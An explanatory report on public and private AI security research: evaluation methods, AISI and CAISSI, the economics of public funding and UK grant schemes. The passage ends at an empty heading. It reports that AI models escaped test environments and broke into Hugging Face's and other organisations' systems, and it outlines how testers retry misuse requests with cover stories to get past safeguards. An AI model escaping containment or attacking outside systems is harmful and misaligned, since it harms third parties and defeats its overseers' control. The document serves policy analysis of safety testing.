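# Government-backed and private AI security research: where public evaluation adds value

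## Who does AI security research, and what makes some of it public?

AI security research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the work is testing. The companies that build AI models test them, as do private groups and the institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. The first of these institutes was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, has been renamed twice in three years, from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI and then to CAISSI.

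### What the tests measure

AI models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data. Developers are the companies that train and release these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though the cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts as frontier any general-purpose system that performs no more than a year behind the best.

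An evaluation is a structured test of such a model. Testers typically give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure ability, for example by giving the model a chemistry exam, or asking it to break into a mock company network, and recording how far it gets. The company Scale AI published an ability test called DualChem in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale intends it to help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry.

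Other evaluations look at behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a tester might ask a model to tidy a folder of files but leave one unlocked subfolder alone, then check whether the model kept out.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop people from misusing a model, and they need tests too. The tester acts as a criminal would, for example by asking for help with a scam email. If the model refuses, the tester tries again with a cover story, then a better one, until the model provides the help or the tester stops trying.

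Safeguards also make a model's abilities harder to measure. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents will fail a test on nerve agents, even if it could answer correctly. Developers therefore frequently give the American centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the centre. Scores from those versions show what someone could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model, which is more than an ordinary customer could do.

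Pre-deployment testing takes place before the developer releases the model, so a developer who learns of a dangerous ability can still add safeguards or postpone the release. Testing after release is also useful, particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose developers may have no arrangement with the testers. According to NIST, the American centre evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

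None of these tests can certify a model as harmless. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize the results much beyond the specific settings of the test. Success in the mock network is good evidence that a model can hack, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a different prompt or better tools.

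### What "security" covers

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which a person uses a model to carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

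Theft and tampering target the model itself. A thief who copies a model can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. Someone who tampers with it could plant a backdoor, a hidden instruction that changes the model's behaviour when a particular signal appears.

Models can also act outside their operators' control, which was mostly a hypothetical concern when governments began hiring testers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic reviewed its own cyber tests and found that its models had broken into the infrastructure of three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes the Anthropic cases to a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner, which gave the models unintended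 internet access. Both companies' incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, so testing carries some of the risk it is meant to measure.

Governments have not kept AI "safety" and "security" apart, although many people would file loss of control under safety and reserve security for criminals and hostile states. When British ministers renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as its concerns, and said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), a minister warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The institute still lists alignment (whether systems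 reliably behave as intended) and control (how to oversee them if they do not) among its research areas.

### Developers, private evaluators and governments

Developers have access to a model first and know it best. They test it in-house throughout its development and usually publish some of the results at release in a report called a system card. These reports often give little detail about how the tests were done, so readers have to take much of them on trust. Brundage and colleagues compare this self-testing to companies "grading their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries.

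Private evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its practices. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in comments to NPR that there are a few dozen in the world. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is among the best known. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Commercial firms have started to enter the field. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Evaluators who work this way are called embedded evaluators.

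Government evaluators are state bodies whose own staff test models. AISI and CAISSI are the main examples.

In what follows, public research means research that a government funds or performs, whether or not anyone outside can read it. The definition is needed because "public" can refer to who pays, who does the work or who can read the results, and these don't always match. When a university team works on an AISI grant, the government pays for research done by people outside it. DualChem came out of a partnership between Scale and CAISSI, but Scale published it. CAISSI has recently stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), so the public cannot read some of the work that government employees do.

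### Four things a government can do

A government that wants more AI security research can hire people and test models itself. NIST reported that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. AISI tests leading models before and after launch.

A government body can also pay outside researchers. The AI Security Institute says it has more than £15 million in grant funding for them. It also gives away some of its tools, including Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and so in effect subsidizes other testers.

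Setting standards is a different job from either. A standard specifies how to carry out a test or secure a system, so that results from different testers can be compared. NIST has set standards for other technologies for more than a century. According to NIST, in 2023 it founded a consortium with over 280 organisations to work on AI measurement, whose current tasks include writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then go into a process led by the private sector. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out the centre's own programme for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. All of these standards are voluntary.

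Finally, a government can accredit private testers after checking that they are competent and independent, and withdraw its approval if they are not. For frontier AI, this is still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that supervises the auditors of listed companies. A nonprofit would write the rules, subject to final government approval, and could bar auditors who broke them.

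An argument for one of these roles may not support another. If companies neglect a useful line of research, that is a reason for someone to fund it. A university grant might be enough, though probably not for a test that depends on classified knowledge of weapons.

### AISI and CAISI

The UK launched AISI on 2 November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months recruiting its first researchers, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), made its mission to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI and gave it three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information among companies, governments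 and the public.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change of name to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and said that the institute's work would stay the same. That was not quite right, because his department now ruled out bias as a focus, whereas the 2023 document had made societal impacts, including biased outputs, one of four priorities for early evaluations. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the parent department, and AISI passed to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

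The American centre, the US AI Safety Institute, also dates from 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI led to its creation inside NIST. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, which announced the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, describes the institute's task as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced systems.

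On 3 June 2025, the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* gives the date). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also added duties that have little to do with safety in the earlier sense, such as assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* judged in May 2026 that the core work had stayed largely the same.

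The centre's latest name comes from President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the order as a change of terminology with no immediate effect on what the law covers. By October CAISI had become CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 mission almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". There may also be a more substantial change under way in who directs the centre, since CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

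### Neither can stop a release

The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public, and sets national vehicle safety standards, as ABC News notes. AISI and CAISI do something similar to crash tests for AI models, but they have no power to block a model's release.

The UK government deliberately gave AISI no regulatory role. It wrote in 2023 that AISI was "not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. AISI still tests under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, appealed to developers not to release systems they could not control, but no legal order backed his appeal. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*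 that the plans Narayan announced included no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

In the United States, CAISI had no permanent basis in law as of May 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported that bills to give it one had not passed. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their strongest models. Prairie Public quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But lawyers writing in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) thought the administration wanted roughly the result of an approval regime without the mandate. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) goes further and calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system, while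 noting that the administration has not published the framework. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how free developers are to refuse. Any pressure on them would come from the White House and the security agencies, though, and CAISI still has no veto of its own.

Other countries have similar institutes, and they cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls the network one of the most tangible results of the international AI summits. Its members compare methods. The UK planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' July 2026 meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). By contrast, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces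 legal duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. But the Act only recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators, NPR reports.

### What is left for government?

In 2023, the UK government said that developers did most AI testing, to no common standard, and that outsiders could not verify the results. It also said that few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that tests touching on national security needed very sensitive knowledge that only governments held. It therefore planned for AISI to do research that academia and industry could not or did not do, and to work with them to avoid duplication.

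Part of that answer is out of date. There are now dozens of private evaluators, one of which has staff inside Anthropic, and in September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. If developers test their own models and hire outsiders to check them, which work should governments still fund, and which should they do themselves?

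## Why would companies leave useful security research undone?

A company pays for research when it expects to earn back more than it spends. But much of the value of research goes to other people, and the company has little reason to count that value. Economists have argued for public funding on this basis since about 1960.

### Knowledge as a public good

A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that the supplier cannot easily withhold from people who have not paid. Street lighting is a common example. Knowledge is close to a public good, since nobody can use it up and excluding people from it is hard, though not impossible.

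Richard Nelson's 1959 paper on the economics of basic research emphasised how hard it is to predict where research will lead. Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some birds a weak strain of the disease. They recovered, and they stayed healthy when he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them. Pasteur then investigated why. A poultry company that had paid for his work would have captured very little of the eventual value of immunology. Nelson thought firms with many product lines were the most likely to pay for basic research, because they had the best chance of using whatever it turned up. Even these firms might be put off by a long wait for an uncertain return.

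Applied research benefits outsiders too. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes improvements to products and processes that "spill over" to other firms, which free-ride on the discovery.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons to expect private firms to do too little research. Research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. The inventor captures only part of the value. And since sharing information costs very little, the ideal price for it is close to zero, which would leave the inventor with almost no income. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are mainly used in other research.

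He gave the example of a metal that turns out to resist high heat. The discovery benefits everyone who uses the metal for that reason, and also the next inventor, who goes on to test similar metals. The discoverer could not use a patent to charge all of them. An AI developer that finds a better way to train models to refuse dangerous requests is in much the same position, because its staff can take the idea with them when they change jobs.

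Selling a discovery is also awkward, because buyers do not know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Someone who has found a way around a developer's safeguards may have to reveal the method to prove that it works.

### Harm to outsiders, and buyers who cannot tell

The people an AI model harms are often not its developer's customers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, the damage was to another company. When a developer decides how much to spend on containment, it will count its own embarrassment and repair bills but leave out most of the damage to others, unless a court or a contract makes it pay for that damage.

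Customers cannot easily reward the more careful developer either. One company may spend heavily on safeguards while its rival does not, yet both can publish system cards reporting good results. A customer who cannot tell the two models apart won't pay extra for the safer one. Independent tests could help customers compare them, but even a well-informed customer pays mainly for its own protection. A law firm cares whether a model leaks client files, but has much less reason to pay for safeguards that prevent the model from helping someone make nerve agents.

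### A safeguard that nobody pays for

Suppose that a new safeguard would cost £30 million to develop and bring society £100 million in benefits, mostly by preventing fraud and cyberattacks, but its developer would receive only £10 million of those benefits. The net benefit to society would be £70 million, but the developer would lose £20 million, so it would not build the safeguard.

Its rivals could share the cost. If five developers would each gain £10 million from the safeguard, they could pay £6 million each and all make a profit. But each would profit more by letting the other four pay, and if enough of them refuse to contribute, the plan fails. Nelson saw cooperative industry laboratories as one possible solution.

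The developer's share of the benefit can also grow. A safeguard might protect its reputation, or spare it from compensating victims if the law makes it liable. Cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, might pay more for a model with the safeguard. The table adds these gains one at a time, using invented figures.

| What the developer gains | Total captured (£m) | Profit or loss after paying £30m (£m) | Does it pay? |
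|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer problems of its own | 10 | −20 | No |
| Also a better reputation (5) | 15 | −15 | No |
| Also lower liability costs (10) | 25 | −5 | No |
| Also sales to cautious customers (10) | 35 | +5 | Yes |

The developer funds the work itself once it captures more than 30% of the benefit. Below that level, the smallest grant that would get the work done equals the developer's shortfall. That is a little over £20 million in the top row and a little over £5 million in the third. In the bottom row, a grant would pay for work the developer would do anyway. A government could also get the safeguard built without funding research, by making developers liable for more of the harm.

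A developer can also capture more of the benefit by keeping the safeguard secret, but everyone else then benefits less. Suppose secrecy reduces the total benefit to £40 million, of which the developer captures £35 million. The developer now funds the work, but society's net gain is £10 million instead of £70 million. Arrow had noticed that the more of the value a firm keeps, the less other people use the information.

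### Inspect

*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, is a good example of a public good. According to its documentation, a test has three parts. A dataset contains the questions, with the right answers or guidance for grading. A solver puts each question to the model, sometimes with extra prompting or tools. A scorer marks the result and may use another AI model to do it. In one sample question, Chloe moves some boots from the bathtub to the pantry after Jackson has left, and the model must say where the boots were at the beginning.

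AISI released Inspect in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use it for free, according to Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*. It also worked with two outside groups, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, on a companion library of ready-made tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described dozens of tests at launch, and the library now has more than 200.

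Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Apollo said some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. One group's use of the software doesn't limit the other's. More than 240 people have contributed to it.

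A company could have written software like Inspect, and Apollo already had. But a company would have struggled to earn much from the benefit to METR, academics and other governments, and charging them would have driven some away. Without a shared tool, each team was building similar software from scratch. AISI is not a neutral judge of its own product, and Inspect's success does not prove that nobody else would have released a comparable tool. Apollo's switch to Inspect is still fairly strong evidence that it is useful, because Apollo gave up software it had already written.

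### Would developers have done the work anyway?

Developers have strong reasons of their own to invest in security. A developer may lose its lead over competitors if its model is stolen, or lose business if its model deletes a customer's files. Anthropic presumably gave up some sales when it limited the release of Mythos Preview.

Companies even pay for some basic research. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises the economist Nathan Rosenberg's explanation. Established firms can plan far enough ahead to treat basic research as a long-term investment, and others do it by accident while working on something practical. Google, for example, is large and established, and could use a security discovery in many products.

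Terence Kealey went much further in a 1996 book, arguing that science would do better without government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes his reading as wide but selective. A narrower objection, that governments may pay for work a company was about to do, is more troubling for AISI and CAISI.

Additionality is the research that happens only because public money paid for it. The added benefit is the total benefit multiplied by the chance that nobody else would have done the work. If the government pays the full £30 million for the £100 million safeguard in the earlier example, and there was a 20% chance that a developer would have built it anyway, the public money adds £80 million of benefit on average. At 50% it adds £50 million, and at 70% it adds £30 million and only breaks even. At 90% the government spends £30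 million to add £10 million.

The project with the largest total benefit may therefore be the wrong one to fund. Suppose another project also costs £30 million and is worth only £60 million, but has a 10% chance of private funding. Publicly funding it adds an expected £54 million, which is more than funding the safeguard adds when a developer has a 50% chance of building it.

This calculation treats the whole grant as a cost. If the developer would otherwise have paid, it now has £30 million to spend on something else, which might be more security research. The calculation also ignores timing. If the developer would have built the safeguard two years later, the grant has provided two years of extra protection. The probability is the hardest number to find, because the developer knows its own plans best and has a reason to understate them if it wants a grant.

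### Does public money displace private money?

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of statistical research on whether public funding leads companies to spend less on their own research and development (R&D), an effect economists call crowding out. On balance, public money replaced private money in 11 of 33 sets of results. Crowding out appeared in 9 of 19 studies of firms or parts of firms, but in only 2 of 14 studies of industries or countries.

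The industry and country results may make public funding look better than it is. A promising technology attracts money from governments and companies at the same time, so both can rise without either causing the other. Public spending may also push up scientists' pay, so that companies spend more without doing more research. David and colleagues did not treat their count as conclusive, because the programmes varied so much. About two-thirds of the results came only from American data, much of it decades old. They also explained how public funding could crowd out private funding. Officials who need to show successes may choose projects with good commercial prospects, which companies would have been willing to fund.

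A simple comparison of funded and unfunded industries has another weakness, since governments may favour industries that are already thriving or try to rescue struggling ones. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, addressed this by studying defence research. Defence budgets rise and fall with wars and terrorist attacks, which have little to do with the commercial prospects of, say, the chemical industry. They combined changes in each country's defence research budget with estimates of the share each industry usually receives, then measured how companies' own spending responded to the resulting changes in public funding.

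One study used data on 26 industries in 26 countries over 23 years, and on more than 12,000 French firms. It found that, on average, a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on R&D. It estimated that about $3.0 billion of defence research funding in the American aerospace industry in 2002 generated an additional $1.9 billion of private research.

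This is good evidence that public money doesn't always crowd out private money, but it is less relevant to AISI or CAISI. Moretti and colleagues counted only public money spent inside companies, whereas government evaluators employ their own staff and AISI's grants go to outside researchers. They found that public research funding for universities and other bodies outside business had no significant effect on companies' R&D. The review by David and colleagues mostly leaves government laboratories aside, but it does describe a study by Toole, one of the reviewers, that is a closer match for AISI's grants. In the American drug industry, public basic research at universities and non-profit institutes led companies to invest more, but only after six to eight years, and AISI is three years old.

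Some of the ways public funding encourages private research could still apply to AI. Governments can pay for tools that many projects need, as AISI did with Inspect. They can also help companies that struggle to raise money, though the largest AI developers do not. Government hiring, however, could reduce private research. If few people know how to test a frontier model well, an institute that recruits ten of them may leave ten fewer for everyone else, at least until more people learn.

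Total R&D is also a flawed measure of success. If a government contract encourages an AI developer to do more research, much of the extra work may go into making models more capable, which could increase the danger. And a fall in private spending can be a good sign. David and colleagues cite a study of American semiconductor firms that spent less on their own R&D when they joined a government-supported consortium. The study suggests that members no longer needed to duplicate one another's work.

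### Which research do developers have least reason to do?

To judge whether a particular AI project needs public money, it is more useful to ask how much of the benefit the developer would capture than to look at averages from aerospace and drugs, which cannot settle the question. How theoretical the work looks is a poor guide to that share. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, wrote that he once believed basic researchers paid little attention to practical uses, but had since learned that many have practical problems firmly in mind. The table ranks kinds of AI security research by a rough judgement of who gains, because the shares have not been measured.

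| Research | Who else gains | Share the developer captures |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting its own model weights | People a thief could attack with the model | High |
| Stopping misuse of its own models | Potential victims, and rivals that copy the method | Medium |
| Testing its own models for dangerous abilities | Governments and the public | Medium or low |
| Comparing models and building shared tools | Customers, governments and other testers | Low |
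| Alignment theory | Every developer and the public, perhaps years later | Very low |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They are among a developer's most valuable assets, so public money for protecting them would probably replace much private spending. The developer may still protect them less than society would like, because it bears only part of the harm a thief could do. Liability or a security requirement might close that gap without a research grant.

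Developers' incentives are more mixed when they test for dangerous abilities. A developer needs to know what its model can do, but a finding that the model could help someone build a weapon might delay a release or frighten customers. It therefore has less reason to search as hard as possible or publish everything than to run the tests at all. It has even less reason to test its competitors' models with the same care, and customers might not trust the comparison if it did. The American centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro helps to provide the testing that competitors have little reason to do.

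Alignment theory includes very general questions, such as how people could tell whether an AI system more capable than them shares their aims. If one developer published an answer, all the others could use it. Developers fund some alignment research, partly because a model that follows instructions well is easier to sell, but that motive is strongest for research that will improve their next product.

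Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that do not need to make a profit, would have to finance research that the market neglects. He also passed on his colleague Charles Hitch's warning that governments, too, tend to avoid risky research. Arrow suggested that the money could go to individual researchers as well as to firms. Nelson thought that universities and public laboratories were generally better places for basic research than companies, because they were more likely to publish their findings in full. For alignment theory, this reasoning favours a university grant over unpublished work inside CAISSI.

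## How do governments choose what to fund and what to do themselves?

The British government has explained its choices in more detail than the American one. It set out a rule when it created AISI in 2023, and AISI added its own priorities in 2025. The rule and the priorities help to decide which subjects deserve public money, but they are less useful for deciding whether civil servants should do the research or pay someone else to do it.

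### The criteria on paper

The UK government's 2023 rule that AISI should do research others could not or did not do covers two situations that need different policies. Universities cannot check a model's answers against secret weapons designs, so the government has to do that itself or give cleared outsiders access to the designs. However, they could study how a model might deceive its operators, and may lack only the money to do it.

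AISI's founding paper also called for evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, went further in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying that checking companies' work is a job for democratic institutions. His argument is about who has the right to judge, so it would hold even if developers' own tests were excellent. It doesn't settle whether a government should run the tests itself or appoint outsiders to do so.

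AISI's own criteria came in May 2025. The AI Security Institute, in *Our Research Agenda*, named three factors that it considers when choosing research areas:

- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security
- whether the most advanced AI makes the risk particularly worse
- whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver the solution

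The agenda lists these as factors, not requirements, and gives them no weights, so a subject can presumably do badly on one and still be included. AISI also says it does not publish its full objectives because some of its work is too sensitive.

The last factor is the easiest to apply too broadly. AISI thinks a government body is good at briefing ministers and security agencies, turning findings into standards that developers and other countries might accept, and testing models as an independent partner of the companies. A private group could do some of this, but it would have more trouble getting other governments to adopt its standards.

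The 2023 rule still seems to apply alongside the new factors. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, repeats the rule almost word for word.

American criteria are more scattered. In 2025 the Trump administration consulted on a new national plan for AI research and asked what kinds of research the private sector was unlikely to fund, which is close to the British rule of 2023. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, relied more on national security. It assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks and to look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in rival countries' models. It also recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the Pentagon, lead a research programme on understanding AI systems, controlling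 them and making them harder to trick.

The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI to decide first which biological disasters matter most, then which model abilities would contribute to them, and only then which tests to write. Developers already run large and costly sets of biology tests. If CAISI built another broad set, it could spend its money on lesser risks and learn little that the companies don't already know.

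### Ways to pay for research

Work that is secret or urgent naturally suits a team of civil servants. AISI's cyber team first works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies to establish how an attack using AI could do serious harm. It then identifies the abilities a model would need and builds tests for them. By 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests, which it could run quickly on an unreleased model. Such tests often underestimate what a skilled attacker could get out of a model, so specialists also prompt it by hand. The team has to repeat all of this for the next model, so a grant with a fixed end date suits the work poorly.

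Grants are better for open questions, where officials do not know which approach will succeed and can afford to wait. AISI has run three schemes:

| Scheme | Launched | Total (£m) | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | 2024 | 8.5 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | 5 | Grants of £50,000 to £200,000 each |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over 27 | Over 60 |

The Systemic Safety Grants total £8.5 million (Werner, 2024, *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*) and pay for research on how AI could disrupt services such as finance, healthcare and energy. The Challenge Fund, announced in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, covers misuse, human oversight and the protection of critical systems. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world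 can apply.

The Challenge Fund is the scheme that comes closest to testing for additionality. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, applicants should offer research that "would not otherwise occur". This is the right test, but applicants have an obvious reason to say they meet it. The page's timetable adds up to between eight and ten weeks from first application to decision, which is quick for an academic grant but far too slow for testing a model that comes out next week.

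The Alignment Project is by far the largest of the three. It drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The five criteria did not include whether a project would have gone ahead without the funding.

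The £27 million combines public and private money. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, several philanthropic funds and the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes. AISI can therefore support far more work than its own contribution would buy, but this makes the effect of British taxpayers' share harder to identify.

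The project's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said applications for a second round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* page now says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A funding gap like this matters more in alignment theory than in fields where companies would fund the work instead.

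Research agencies take bigger risks. DARPA and its younger British counterpart, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), give programme managers a budget and considerable freedom to pursue a difficult technical goal, and accept that many projects will fail. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, for example, set out to find mathematical guarantees that an AI system would stay within safe limits. This model partly answers the warning Arrow relayed, that governments tend to avoid risky research. It is less suitable for routine testing, where a failed project would leave officials without a result they needed.

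Joint laboratories bring together people who know the threats and people who know the science. In November 2024 the UK government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) lists partners including the intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. An Oxford computer scientist may know a great deal about attacks on AI systems but little about which ones hostile states are trying, while GCHQ may know what those states are trying but less about the underlying science.

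LASR began with £8.22 million of public money and a "catalytic" model, in which the government hoped industry would add more, according to Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research*. This model can stretch a small budget, but it can also lead the laboratory to favour projects with good commercial prospects, which David and colleagues identified as the kind companies might have funded without help.

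Contracts work best when officials can describe what they want to buy, such as a tool that checks hospital software for flaws. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* includes cyber and national security among its targets. It is also meant to help British start-ups grow, so a bid from one may win even if a foreign company or a university could do the security work better.

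### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a package for AI worth around £600 million. These are its main security items, from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026):

| Item | £m | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Using AI to detect and counter biological threats |
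| Other biosecurity work | 65 | Surveillance of diseases, vaccines and treatments |
| National vulnerability centre | 70 | Using AI to find flaws in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Using AI to improve cyber defences |

The money for AISI is in addition to its existing budget, but the announcement does not specify how many years the money covers. The announcement also included £60 million for research contracts in healthcare and AI security. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists the rest, including a chip design academy, a prize for AI solutions to public problems and an investment fund for British companies.

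AISI therefore gets about a fifth of the package. Roughly half goes to defending the country against diseases and cyberattacks, whether or not an AI model was involved. A new vaccine, for example, is useful against a natural outbreak as well as an engineered one. This spending also helps protect against models that AISI never tests, such as one a criminal group has modified.

The AI Biosecurity Lab's first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the government paper reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Its name resembles AISI's, but it will not mainly test AI models. The case for public funding is fairly strong, because a vaccine against a disease that may never spread has few buyers.

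The lab will be an independent non-profit, which can take money from companies and charities more easily than a ministry can. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (the sum is really in pounds), sees a strategy of creating institutions outside existing departments. That fits the lab better than AISI, which is still part of the civil service. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised the lab up to £200 million, twice the government's contribution, mostly as free use of their models. The cost to the companies is probably lower, since computing time costs them less than they charge for it.

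The News International's *World's first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics* reports that Ben Spencer, the opposition's AI spokesman, called the package a "shopping list of projects" without a strategy. He has a point, because the Treasury gave a purpose for each item but did not compare them. Readers cannot tell why AISI should get £120 million and the vulnerability centre £70 million, rather than the reverse.

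Events may have influenced the funding package as much as any criteria did. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects it to the security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models earlier in the year, which happened early enough to have shaped the budget. Governments and companies also shut down websites two days before the announcement, after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, but that was too late to affect the budget.

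Ministers have also given AISI more to do. In October they asked it to help develop ways of containing AI agents that cause harm, according to Infosecurity Magazine. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that at the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said AISI would publish details of new international standards. Governments are well placed to do this work because a company cannot negotiate on Britain's behalf, but AISI's testers may have to find time for it.

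### Four cases

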